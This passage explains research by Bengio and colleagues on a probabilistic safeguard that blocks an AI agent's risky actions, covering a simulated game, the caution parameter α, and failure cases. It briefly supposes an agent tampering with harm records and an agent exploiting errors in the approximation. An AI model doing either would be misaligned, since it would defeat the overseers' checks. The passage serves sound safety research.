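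Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game with ten possible actions. Rewards depended on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no features, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. When α was close to zero, the safeguard blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it performed much like a safeguard based on the average chance of harm, and sometimes did worse on both explosions and reward. With 1,024 equally probable hidden lists, the theorem's guarantee at δ = 5 percent requires α below about 0.005 percent, which is well within the cautious range.

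The method has an advantage when two theories differ only about something that hasn't happened yet. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts recorded harm. The evidence can't distinguish them as long as the recording works properly. With a low enough α, the observer very probably keeps both theories, so it can avoid a first instance of tampering with the records if tampering is harmful under the first theory.

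Several problems must be solved before anyone could use the method with a powerful AI system. Bengio and colleagues don't know how to limit the method's excessive caution. Neural networks would probably have to approximate the posterior probabilities, and the agent might learn to exploit errors in the approximation. The calculation is easy with a short list of goal hypotheses, but the guarantee still requires the list to include the true one.

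The reported limit on the chance of harm can be wrong when no hypothesis on the list is fully correct. Suppose the agent seeks the exit in bright rooms and coins in dark ones, taking the coin door is harmful, and the list contains only "exit" and "coins". The typical record of 50 choices favors "exit" so strongly that the observer drops "coins" at any ordinary value of α and reports the 10 percent error rate of "exit" as the limit. In dark rooms, however, the agent takes the coin door 90 percent of the time. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future work on partial theories might remove the need for one fully correct theory.
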